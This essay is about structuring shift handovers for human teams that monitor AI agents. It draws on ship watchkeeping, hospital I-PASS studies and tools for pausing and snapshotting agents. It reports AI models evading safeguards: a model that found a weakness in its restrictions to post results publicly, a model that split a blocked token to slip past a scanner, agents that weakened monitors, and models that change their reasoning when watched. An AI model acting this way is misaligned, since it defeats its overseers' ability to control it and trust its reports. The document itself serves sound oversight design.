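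When a control is about to become useless, its replacement should be working before the old one fails. Han and Boyle call this a control handoff. The team tests the new control, carries over any restriction already in force, and only then retires the old one. Doing this during a shift change would be a bad idea, because half the people present are still learning how the old control works.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it can't show how often agents get around controls in this way. In its example, though, agents can do so just by getting better at delivering parcels, even if they don't want to escape supervision.

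### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Suppose the 40 agents together take 30 actions a minute, less than one per agent, and 1% of these actions are consequential, meaning that they make an entry in the record false or create something the record should include. During a 15-minute briefing the agents take 450 actions, of which 4.5 are consequential on average. The chance that none is consequential, and that the record is therefore still current at the end, is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%.

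| Length of briefing | Actions taken meanwhile | Changes missed on average | Chance that the record is still current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 9 | 1 in 8,500 |

The calculation assumes that the agents work at a steady pace, that each action independently has a 1% chance of mattering, and that nobody updates the record or notices a change during the briefing. The 1% is invented. If only one action in 1,000 mattered, the team would miss an average of 0.45 changes in 15 minutes, and the record would have a 64% chance of staying current. A company would have to count the changes during its own handovers to know which rate is closer to its own.

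Real changes are also likely to come in bunches. An agent that revises its plan may start a helper and schedule a new action within the same minute. If consequential actions always came in threes, the team would still miss an average of 4.5 during a briefing, but the chance of missing none would rise to about 22%. Whenever the team missed any, it would miss at least three.

Longer briefings therefore have a drawback that they mostly don't have at sea. An officer who spends another ten minutes explaining the traffic leaves the relieving officer better informed, provided they both keep looking out of the window. If the team monitoring the agents spends ten more minutes going over the record, the agents can take another 300 actions in that time.

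One remedy is to reorder the briefing. Some entries are as predictable as a ship's position. Agent 12's key will still expire at 10:15 pm unless someone renews it, and the email to 1,400 customers will still have gone out at noon. Wilk can explain these first, then spend the last three minutes checking the live systems again for the entries that agents can change. The agents will take only 90 actions in those three minutes, so the chance that the record is current at the relief rises from 1% to about 40%. He should mention the most dangerous item at the beginning, in case an alarm cuts the briefing short, and check its state again at the end.

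Handing over in batches would also help. Suppose Wilk hands over ten agents at a time and spends just under four minutes on each batch. Each batch takes about 28 actions during its own briefing, so the number of changes missed across all four batches falls from 4.5 to about 1.1. This works only if one of Marsh's reviewers starts watching each batch as soon as Marsh takes it over. Wilk and Marsh are also in charge of different agents for a quarter of an hour, so the software has to show clearly who has which. Agents that share helpers or notes should be handed over in the same batch.

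Under the MASS Code, a console that shows alerts for several ships should similarly let an operator pass the alerts for selected ships to another console. But autonomous ships rarely share a memory, so they are easier to separate than agents. If the parcel company's agents are too closely connected to divide, the team may have to pause some of them instead.

### Agents that notice monitoring

A ship responds to its rudder the same way whether or not anyone is on the bridge. Monitoring teams can't assume the same of an AI agent. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it "evaluation awareness", and some models also respond to being told that a monitor is reading their work.

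The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published findings on monitorability in December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor an agent is to have a second AI model read its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

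Written reasoning is becoming less informative partly because models need less of it. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

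In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure is easy to misread, because a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily decided that it is, and may behave the same way whatever it decides. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's results. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts in its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2 scored six or more out of ten for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high is supposed to mean that the awareness was connected to a particular choice the model made. But cheema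 found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a monitoring team knows to be cautious about tests but can't tell how far to discount them.

Predictable gaps in attention matter more with a system that can notice monitoring than with a ship. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

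This affects how much weight Marsh should give different parts of the record. Wilk may have written that agent 12 will test the way back before it switches the logins. If he took this from the agent's written reasoning, it tells her only what the agent intended, and the agent may later change its mind without writing that down. If he took it from the scheduler, a test is at least due at a definite time, and she can check at 9:30 whether it ran.

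## Using pauses, snapshots and software monitors that a ship does not have

Wilk and Marsh could keep the record from going out of date by pausing the agents during the handover conversation. A ship's officers can't do this, because wind and current keep moving a ship after its engines stop, and other ships keep coming. A monitoring team can also save a copy of an agent, compare it with an earlier copy, and run it again from the saved point, whereas an officer can't return a ship to its state before a bad turn.

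### How each operation works

A language model does nothing between requests. To pause an agent, the harness lets the current action finish, saves the result and holds back the next request to the model. Anything the agent has already started elsewhere, such as a copying job, a scheduled script or a helper with its own harness, carries on, so a full pause has to stop these too.

Stopping also takes time. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the parcel company's agents took that long to stop, they would perform about 17 more actions at the 30 a minute assumed earlier. The team should therefore start making lists only after the harness confirms that every agent has stopped.

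A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's state, but systems differ in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems. Some save the harness's records, such as the conversation, the agent's memory and the next steps. Others save the files the agent is working on. The most thorough save the agent's whole virtual computer, including running programs. An agent called Hermes can save its files automatically before changing them, but by default it keeps only the last 20 snapshots of a project and leaves out any file over 10 megabytes. On a busy day, the snapshot from the last relief could be gone by the next one, so a team should make its own snapshot at each relief and keep it.

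*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about two. At that speed, saving 40 agents one after another would take less than half a second, so nearly all the time in a paused handover would be spent on people talking.

Software can compare two snapshots by listing the same things in each, such as files, permissions, helpers, scheduled actions and unused approvals, and showing the differences. The best snapshot to start from is the one taken at the last relief, because the comparison then covers the whole shift. At the parcel company, comparing 4 pm with 8 am would reveal the script that agent 14 scheduled for 2 am, even if nobody on the day team had noticed it. But if an agent gained access to payroll at noon and lost it at 2 pm, the snapshots would match, so the team also needs the log. The comparison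 also wouldn't draw attention to agent 12's key if its 10:15 pm expiry was already set when the day began.

"Replay" can mean stepping through the record of what an agent did, which looks the same every time, or starting a copy of the agent from an old snapshot and letting it run again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of the second kind. A model built to work for very long periods had got around restrictions during internal use, so OpenAI paused access to it, then reran a small set of those sessions with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The model did not necessarily repeat the same action in each rerun, because its choices are partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the conditions perfectly.

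One clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of five, three reruns will all look clean 51% of the time, and ten will 11% of the time.

*Planarian* (2026) is a system for running agents that combines snapshots with rollback and forking. Rollback returns an agent's working environment to an earlier state, and forking starts another copy from a saved state. Marsh could fork agent 12 and rehearse the 10 pm login switch on the copy. The copy would have to use dummy accounts and have no live credentials, or the rehearsal might lock out real customers.

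An agent restored to an earlier state may not remember what it did after that point. Suppose the team returns agent 22 to its state at 11:30 am because some of its files are damaged. It could then send the same 1,400 customers a second email about tonight's interruption. To avoid such repetition, Planarian gives agents information about the restored state and past outcomes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together and adds a memory of its earlier attempts. A team without such software can write the agent a list of what it has already done.

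### A handover built around a pause

In a paused handover, the incoming team first makes its own checks while the agents are still working. Unless the teams defer the relief because of a risky action, they then take about 20 minutes to go through these steps.

1. **Stop new consequential actions (two minutes).** Wilk blocks anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Actions already under way continue to a safe stopping point, and the harness then pauses the agents. The software monitors keep running.
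2. **Save (a few seconds).** Software takes a snapshot of every agent, along with the shared notes, the scheduler and the list of approvals. It does this after everything has stopped, so the parts match.
3. **List the differences (under a minute).** Software compares the new snapshot with the one from the last relief and groups the changes by agent.
4. **Brief (ten minutes).** Wilk covers the five topics that need discussion, and any change that nobody on his team can explain.
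5. **Verify (two minutes).** Marsh's team opens the entries that worry it most and checks them against the snapshot. It also looks for anything that has arrived from outside since the pause began.
6. **Transfer (five minutes).** Wilk and Marsh go through the transfer sequence, and the software records that she is in charge.
7. **Resume.** Marsh restarts the agents in batches, beginning with those that can do least harm, and gives them the current time and any news. She restarts agent 12 last, after checking that the plan for switching back still works.

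The main benefit is that nothing changes while both teams are looking at it. If Marsh returns to an entry about an agent's files or helpers ten minutes after Wilk explained it, the entry will still be true. Restarting in batches also keeps her from getting alarms from all 40 agents in her first minute in charge.

### What the pause costs

Pausing 40 agents for 20 minutes three times a day loses 40 of the 960 agent-hours they would otherwise work each day (40 × 24), or about 4%. A job that would take ten days without pauses would take about ten hours longer. If each agent also needs five minutes to get going again after each pause, the daily loss rises to 50 agent-hours, or about 5%.

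At the rates assumed for the briefing example, the agents would take 600 actions in 20 minutes, and about six would make the record wrong or incomplete. Each pause loses about 13 agent-hours of work, or a little over two for each missed change it prevents. That seems worthwhile for agents that can delete databases but excessive for agents that are tidying up test files.

Read-only operation is a milder alternative, in which the agents can look things up, plan and prepare work, but can't change anything outside their own workspace. How much this slows them depends on the job. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a developer's account, describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro, Amazon's coding service. That agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, so a read-only period would hardly affect it. The parcel company's agents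 write data much more often, and the table assumes that they could continue half their work.

| During the 20 minutes | Work lost each day | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all 40 agents | 40 agent-hours (4.2%) | The outside world |
| Make all 40 read-only | 20 agent-hours (2.1%) | The outside world and the agents' own plans, notes and summaries |
| Pause only the 11 agents that need discussion | 11 agent-hours (1.1%) | The outside world and anything the other 29 agents work on |
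| Pause none | None | Everything |

Read-only operation prevents most immediate harm but doesn't keep the record current. An agent can still compact its context and lose an instruction, or prepare 50 changes and make them all as soon as the restriction ends. Reading can also have effects, since some services charge for each request and heavy searches could slow the parcel company's old database while its staff are using it. The restriction also has to be enforced through the agents' credentials, not a written instruction.

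A sensible compromise for the parcel company would be to pause the 11 agents and make the other 29 read-only. On the same assumption, the company would lose about 25 agent-hours a day, or 2.7%. Agents that answer customers are harder to pause, so the company could hand those over in batches while the rest keep replying.

### What a pause cannot hold still

Customers, suppliers and banks keep working while an agent is paused. Agent 12's key still expires at 10:15 pm, and agent 18's promise to the supplier still falls due at six. New invoices keep arriving in the old database while agent 7's copy of it is 62% complete, so when the agent resumes it has to check for invoices added during the pause.

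A team can't take back what an agent has already sent, either. In one of OpenAI's examples, its long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions around it and then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was limited because the post contained a useful training method, but a customer list would have been just as hard to recall.

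Another difficulty with rolling an agent back is that it restores only the saved parts. Parts outside the snapshot may stay as they are, and the outside world does not go back. Wu and colleagues point out that the resulting combination of states may never have existed before. They identify five ways it can go wrong, which the table illustrates with examples from the parcel company.

| Problem after a rollback | Example |
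|---|---|
| The snapshot left out part of the agent's state | Agent 33 returns to this morning's plan, but its two helpers continue with this afternoon's |
| The restored parts come from different times | A damaged copy comes back, along with a later note that the repaired copy passed its check |
| Something outside has changed | The agent's notes contain an approval that Pryce has since withdrawn |
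| The agent makes a different choice the second time | Agent 31 uses its approval to delete a different test database |
| The snapshot contains no record of an outside effect | A payment went through after the save, and the agent pays again |

The researchers tested five systems on 347 benchmark tasks each and found that such failures were common, though the mix varied with what each system saved. More complete snapshots would help with only some of these problems. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a consistent snapshot can contain a plan whose assumptions are out of date. Someone still has to decide whether the agent should continue from it.

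Stopping halfway through an action such as the login switch can also do more harm than finishing it. If an agent can't reach a safe stopping point quickly, one reviewer should watch it until it finishes the action while the other reviewers pause their agents.

### Permissions after an agent is replaced, copied or rolled back

Zhu and Wang propose a ledger that gives each new version of an agent its own identity, even if its files are identical to an older version's, and records what that version may do. They summarise the rule for copies as "Forking creates principals, not authority", where a principal is anything that can hold permissions.

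When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger blocks the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so they can never both act. For copying, the ledger similarly blocks the original and divides its remaining allowance among the copies. In the prototype, each type of permission goes to only one copy, so two copies can't both have permission to send payments.

A rollback restores old files as a new version. It doesn't recover money already spent, and the new version can't reuse an old authorisation. The ledger enforces a revocation by refusing the next request from any descendant, so nobody has to find every copy first. If the owner wants work to continue after that, someone independent of the agent has to issue a new grant.

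The spending rule is a simple inequality:

C + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Suppose Pryce gives an agent $1,000 for computing time. B is this original grant, C is the total all versions have spent so far, and each b is what one active version may still spend.

| Event | Spent so far | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Pryce issues the grant | $0 | $1,000 |
| The agent spends $300 | $300 | $700 |
| A new version replaces it | $300 | $700 for the new version |
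| The new version spends $100 | $400 | $600 |
| Two copies replace that version | $400 | $350 and $250 |
| The first copy spends $50 | $450 | $300 and $250 |
| The team rolls the first copy back to the morning snapshot | $450 | $300 and $250 |
| Pryce revokes the original agent's authority | $450 | $0 |

The rollback is the easiest step to get wrong. The morning snapshot contains a balance of $1,000, and if the agent could use that balance, the two copies could spend another $1,250, bringing total spending to $1,700 on a grant of $1,000. A rollback can also restore a one-time approval that has already been used. If agent 31 has deleted its test database and the team then rolls the agent back, its notes will contain an approval that looks unused.

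While a replacement has a reserved place in the ledger but hasn't taken over, the prototype blocks the old version from starting any action that needs the ledger's permission. This nearly read-only state also applies if an upgrade is half complete at relief, but it's still better not to schedule upgrades for shift changes.

In the researchers' own tests, the prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 runs (32 cases, each run two ways) and passed 16 more tests in which they made it crash partway through. It doesn't verify who is sending a request, and a company would need that check before relying on it. At a handover, it helps to take each agent's version and remaining allowance from the ledger rather than from the agent's notes.

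### AI monitors that never go off shift

An AI monitor doesn't need to sleep, so it could in principle watch an agent from the first day of a run to the last, and people might then need no handover. This would help in cases like one incident in which a long-running OpenAI model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and if the watch had changed between steps, neither team would have seen the whole sequence.

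OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That same day, it temporarily shut down a service used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The monitor covered internal use of the model, so the compromise doesn't prove that the monitor failed, but a monitor's clean record is evidence only about the activity it covers.

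OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of internal monitoring the company had in place by October. Probes read signals from inside the model, an AI reviewer and an investigating agent look at suspicious cases, an automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that from 1 August to 18 October the company's agents succeeded without human intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns, and typical problems are a machine that fails or a measurement that stops improving. The 79% doesn't show how well AI can monitor other agents, because watching a training run is closer to watching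 the gauges in an engine room than to supervising an agent that can make payments and rewrite its own notes. Even with training runs, about one task in five failed or needed a person.

AI monitors also go through handovers, because they too have to compact their context. On the ninth day of a run, a monitor may rely on its own summaries of the first eight. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training improved this. A monitor built on a similar model could forget what it was supposed to look for.

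Upgrading a monitor is also a handover. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious, then adjusted them to interrupt people less often. After such a change, a fall from ten alerts on Monday to four on Thursday could mean the agents are behaving better or the monitor is less sensitive. A company can run the old and new monitors side by side for a day and have someone review the cases where their results differ. The handover record should include the monitor's version and the time it last changed.

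A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent it watches, especially if both use the same model. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 5.3%, so the second monitor adds much less protection than it seems to. Zhu and Wang require whoever certifies a new version of an agent to be under separate control from whoever proposed it. That would stop an agent from approving its own successor, but two monitors under separate control could still use the same model and make the same mistakes.

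Agents can interfere with monitors too. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A monitor that has run without a break since Monday may therefore no longer have the settings the team gave it, so each incoming team needs to check them.

Someone still has to act on what a monitor finds, and that person needs the authority to decide and must know that the decision is theirs. In Somarouthu's example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because Kiro's responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had written a diagnosis and recommended what to do next. The engineer on call only had to read it, make a decision and type one sentence. This is one success in a developer's account of his own team's product, but it suggests that AI can greatly reduce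 how much an incoming team has to read.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that AI systems should get more autonomy only when each safeguard has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to call. That person has to change at every relief, even if the signal and response stay the same all day. If a monitor pauses agent 12 at 10:20 pm, the parcel company has ten minutes left to switch customers back to the old database. Marsh can do it only if the alert reaches her, someone has renewed the key, and she already knows about the 10:30 deadline.

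## Finding out whether the handover works

The parcel company could follow every step of its handover and still not know whether Marsh would notice a failed login switch at 10:20 pm in time to reverse it by 10:30. Most of the evidence that structured handovers reduce harm comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at every shift change.

### The I-PASS study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues, covers children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada where junior doctors adopted a handover method called I-PASS. For each patient, the outgoing doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and a plan for what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

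Besides giving doctors a list of headings, the hospitals trained them in a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior doctors watch them hand over and give feedback, and promoted the method with posters. Researchers counted errors for six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year. A research nurse at each hospital searched the medical records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who didn't know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

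| Incidents per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Preventable injuries | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The two periods covered 5,516 and 5,224 admissions. Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, while a handover took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. Better handovers can't affect unpreventable injuries, shown in the last row, so a large fall there would have suggested that the nurses were simply finding fewer incidents.

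The main weakness is that the study compares results before and after the change, with no group of hospitals that kept the old method throughout. Anything else that improved in the meantime, such as new software or another safety campaign, may have contributed. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation, but a general improvement is still possible. The nurses also knew which period they were in. Starmer and colleagues think the new method is the most likely cause but accept that their design can't prove it.

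The results varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At one of the other three, they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that could be chance. One hospital, where the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, accounts for 155 of the overall drop of 368 errors. Without it, the overall fall would have been about 17%. Errors in taking patients' histories and examining them fell from 43 to zero, a drop so complete that people may also have changed how they recorded or classified these errors. Medication errors, which made up almost half the total at the start, barely changed.

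Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell which part of it caused it. An AI company that copied only the five headings, which are the easiest part to copy, might leave out the part that worked.

### What a checklist score leaves out

Doctors at all nine hospitals included more of the required information in their handovers, but at three of the hospitals errors didn't fall significantly. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result. It examined 705 electronic handovers and found marked improvement in eight of nine elements, which lasted for 18 months, but no significant change in rates of readmission or of complications such as urinary infections. Those outcomes also depend on the operation and on what happens after patients go home, so the better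 handovers may still have made a difference. But the study shows that checklist scores can improve a lot without a significant change in the outcomes people care about.

Other studies have been more encouraging. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* concludes from recent research that methods like I-PASS can lead to lasting improvements in safety and communication in many settings, but adds that their use by more experienced doctors needs further study. Some of the research measures only what doctors write and say during the handover. For example, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, reports significant improvements in every element of the framework, which is a real achievement in a hospital short of supplies and reliable records.

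A checklist score for agents would have the same limits. The record that Wilk's team wrote would score 22 out of 22 whether or not the copy checker was really faulty, and even if Marsh had been reading a message while Wilk explained the record. The score also can't reveal a hazard that the checklist has no heading for. A low score is still worth acting on, because an incoming team can't use information that nobody gave it. But a high score mostly shows that the outgoing team filled in the form, and the team will get better at doing that if managers reward high scores.

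### What people do in control rooms

Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handover practices in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. They used notes from 422 hours of observation, and researchers had made most of those notes for other purposes. They found 19 of the 21 practices in at least one setting.

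Mission control had the most elaborate handovers. The outgoing and incoming controllers overlapped for an hour. The incoming controller for the shuttle's mechanical systems heard from three supporting colleagues as well as from the person going off duty, and then briefed the incoming flight director. The outgoing shift could hear all this and correct any mistake. A monitoring team could copy that with little effort. If Marsh explained the state of the run to Pryce while Wilk listened, Wilk would find out what Marsh had misunderstood before he went home.

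Outgoing controllers also explained where they stood on decisions that others might reopen. One thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth, and he told his replacement this so that the replacement could defend that view if the question came up again. Similarly, Wilk could explain why agent 12's switch should wait if the test of the way back fails. Marsh would then find it easier to resist a manager who wanted to go ahead anyway.

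In 16 handovers at mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions, but only eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", challenged what they had heard. Most of the others asked for more detail or checked that the person had understood. If even these controllers seldom questioned what they were told, a tired reviewer probably won't do so unless reminded to.

The observers never saw anyone repeat information back to check it, which I-PASS requires. Neither study shows whether it helps, because I-PASS introduced it along with other changes, and the control-room observers may have missed it while mostly studying something else. Patterson and colleagues say they didn't evaluate whether any of the 21 practices worked. They had no similar control rooms with worse handovers to compare, so they can't show that an hour's overlap prevents accidents, but they do show that an organisation willing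 to pay for it can make it routine. For a monitoring team on eight-hour shifts, an hour at each relief would add 12.5% to staff time.

### How good is the sea model?

There appears to be no published count of ship accidents by how long after a change of watch they happened, so nobody can say whether the minutes after a change are unusually dangerous, or whether the written procedure makes them safer. Seafarers have relieved one another for centuries, but that doesn't show how well the procedure works.

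The published counts don't show whether accidents are more common just after a relief. *Analysis of the Impact of Daylight on Grounding and Collision Accidents* (Yurt and Nas, 2025) sorts 451 accidents in the Istanbul and Çanakkale straits between 2001 and 2016 into the six four-hour watches. It reports significantly more in the night watches, much as Vinagre-Ríos and colleagues had found for collisions worldwide. But a collision at 12:05 am and another at 3:55 am both count towards the midnight watch, though one came just after a relief and the other almost four hours later. The Norwegian Maritime Authority notes that some people who fell asleep on duty were near the end of a watch and others had just begun, but gives no numbers for either.

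Researchers could make the missing count of collisions in the first half-hour of each watch. Together, those half-hours make up one-eighth of the day. If relief made no difference, about 145 of the 1,163 collisions that Vinagre-Ríos and colleagues studied would fall in them, and chance variation would usually leave the number between about 123 and 168. An increase of a fifth, to 174, would be more than chance usually produces. But people round the times of accidents to the hour, which is also when most watches change, so researchers would need exact times from the ships' data recorders. They would also need each ship's actual watch schedule.

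Accident reports could also reveal poor handovers, but people who classify the reports don't always look for them. Gommosani, Turan and Kurt (2021) reviewed more than 200 reports from Britain, Australia and Canada in *Analysis of Maritime Accidents due to Poor Situational Awareness*. Their categories include poor teamwork, fatigue and inactive lookouts, but not the change of watch. An accident like the grounding of the Bosphorus could easily be classified as poor teamwork.

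The review's figures also give no sign that compulsory training solved the problem of poor teamwork on the bridge. Officers have had to take a course in bridge teamwork since 2012, but poor teamwork made up 22% of the causes in the earlier reports and 21% in the later ones, while missing or inactive lookouts rose from 7% to 14%. These are shares of the causes of accidents that happened, so they can't show how many accidents the course prevented.

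Andrew Moll, Britain's chief inspector of marine accidents, has questioned the watchkeeper's role, a more basic issue than the relief. In the 2024 annual report of the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), published in July 2025, he pointed to recent collisions, including that of the cargo ship Solong with an anchored tanker, and concluded that there was a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age". In his statement, which appears in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*, he argues that people make poor monitors, that they find other things to do when they have too little to occupy them, and that they can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them of trouble.

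One such safeguard is the watch alarm, which alerts others on board if the officer on the bridge stops responding. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of the 81 collisions, groundings and similar accidents it had investigated since 2009 involved an officer alone on watch in darkness or poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both. According to the trade publisher Riviera, investigators have often found these alarms turned off or silenced. We can't tell from this how many ships arrive safely with the alarm off. The findings are still a warning to monitoring teams, whose alerts are easier to silence than a ship's and probably more annoying.

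International rules are unlikely to change soon. A marine safety consultant quoted in the BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash* expects new measures could take four to ten years.

Moll's criticism is mostly about what happens between reliefs. Even after a perfect handover, a rested and well-informed officer can spend the next hour looking at a phone. The rules for relief are best treated as a list of failures that experienced seafarers thought worth preventing. They are a sensible place for an AI company to start, but it shouldn't assume that anyone has measured how well they work.

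### Testing what the new team knows

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of handovers between human teams monitoring AI agents. Liu tested only handovers between agents, as did KC and Budathoki. Bishop and colleagues studied people's reports but did not have successors use them. A monitoring team therefore has to test its own handovers. It can do this with practice agents and have someone outside the shift run the tests.

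The simplest test is for Joan Pryce to call each of Marsh's reviewers separately ten minutes after the relief, ask them to put their notes away, and have them name the open items most likely to need quick action. She could also ask what they would do if customers couldn't log in at 10:10 pm, which tests whether they can foresee trouble as well as recall a list.

Reviewers can consult the record, so they don't need to memorise all 22 entries. The questions should cover only what a reviewer might have to act on before having time to look it up. On that evening, this would be the expiry of agent 12's key, the 10:30 deadline, the stop on payroll, the disabled copy checker and the promise to the supplier.

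Pryce should compare the answers with the systems that hold the facts. If she compares them with Wilk's record instead, any item he forgot will be missing from both, and the handover will look perfect.

An average score can also mislead. Suppose four reviewers each remember four of the five items. If each forgets a different one, at least three of them remember each item. If all four forget that the key expires, the average is still 80%, but nobody will renew the key. Pryce should therefore count the items that nobody remembered, and treat even one as a failure.

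### Planting harmless items

Pryce could test whether information survives several reliefs by planting items in the record without telling the shift teams. She could attach them to practice agents. One might be a promise to send a report to an invented supplier, and another a doubt about whether a dummy log is working. Two days later, after six reliefs, she would check whether each item is still there and still correct.

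Twenty planted items would nearly double the length of a 22-line record, so she should plant two at a time and repeat the test ten times. Suppose 14 of the 20 survive. If q is the chance that an item survives one relief, then:

q⁶ = 14/20 = 0.70, so q = 0.70^(1/6) ≈ 0.94

The teams are losing about 6% of items at each relief. At that rate, an item has only a 17% chance (0.70⁵) of lasting through the 30 reliefs of a ten-day run. The estimate is rough because it is based on just 20 items, and the true loss at each relief could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

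Knowing which kinds of items were lost is often more useful than knowing how many. If all ten promises survived the handover but only four of the ten doubts did, the teams need a better way to write down doubts rather than a longer briefing.

Pryce can plant an item in the handover record to test whether people pass on what they have read, or put a dummy job only in the scheduler to test whether they find something nobody told them about. She has to keep her own list of what she planted, remove it all afterwards, and never use a real customer or a working permission. The items also have to look ordinary, because reviewers will take special care of an obvious test, such as a promise to "Test Supplier Ltd".

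### Rehearsing a stop

A stop drill tests whether the people who have just taken over can use their authority to stop an agent. Five minutes after the relief, a practice agent begins deleting dummy files and sets off an alarm. The new team passes if the harness confirms within two minutes that the agent has stopped. A simple script can act as the agent, so it doesn't matter whether a real one would recognise the drill.

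The drill can fail because the alarm rings on Wilk's phone, because Marsh's login has expired, or because two reviewers each think the other is dealing with it. The team should record the reason as well as the time. It should also run the drill in the middle of shifts for comparison. If the team takes four minutes then too, better handovers won't fix the delay.

Suppose the team passes 60 drills in a row. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each drill independently fails with probability p, the chance of 60 passes is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 60 passes only 5% of the time:

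(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect record in 60 drills still allows a true failure rate of up to about 5% (3/60). This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of trials.

| Drills with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at three drills a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Under 4 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 days |
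| 60 | 4.9% | 20 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 years and 9 months |

The failure rate is probably lower than 5%, but 60 clean drills can't rule out a rate that high. With three reliefs a day, a 5% rate would leave the team unable to stop an agent in time after about one relief a week. One failure in the 60 drills would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

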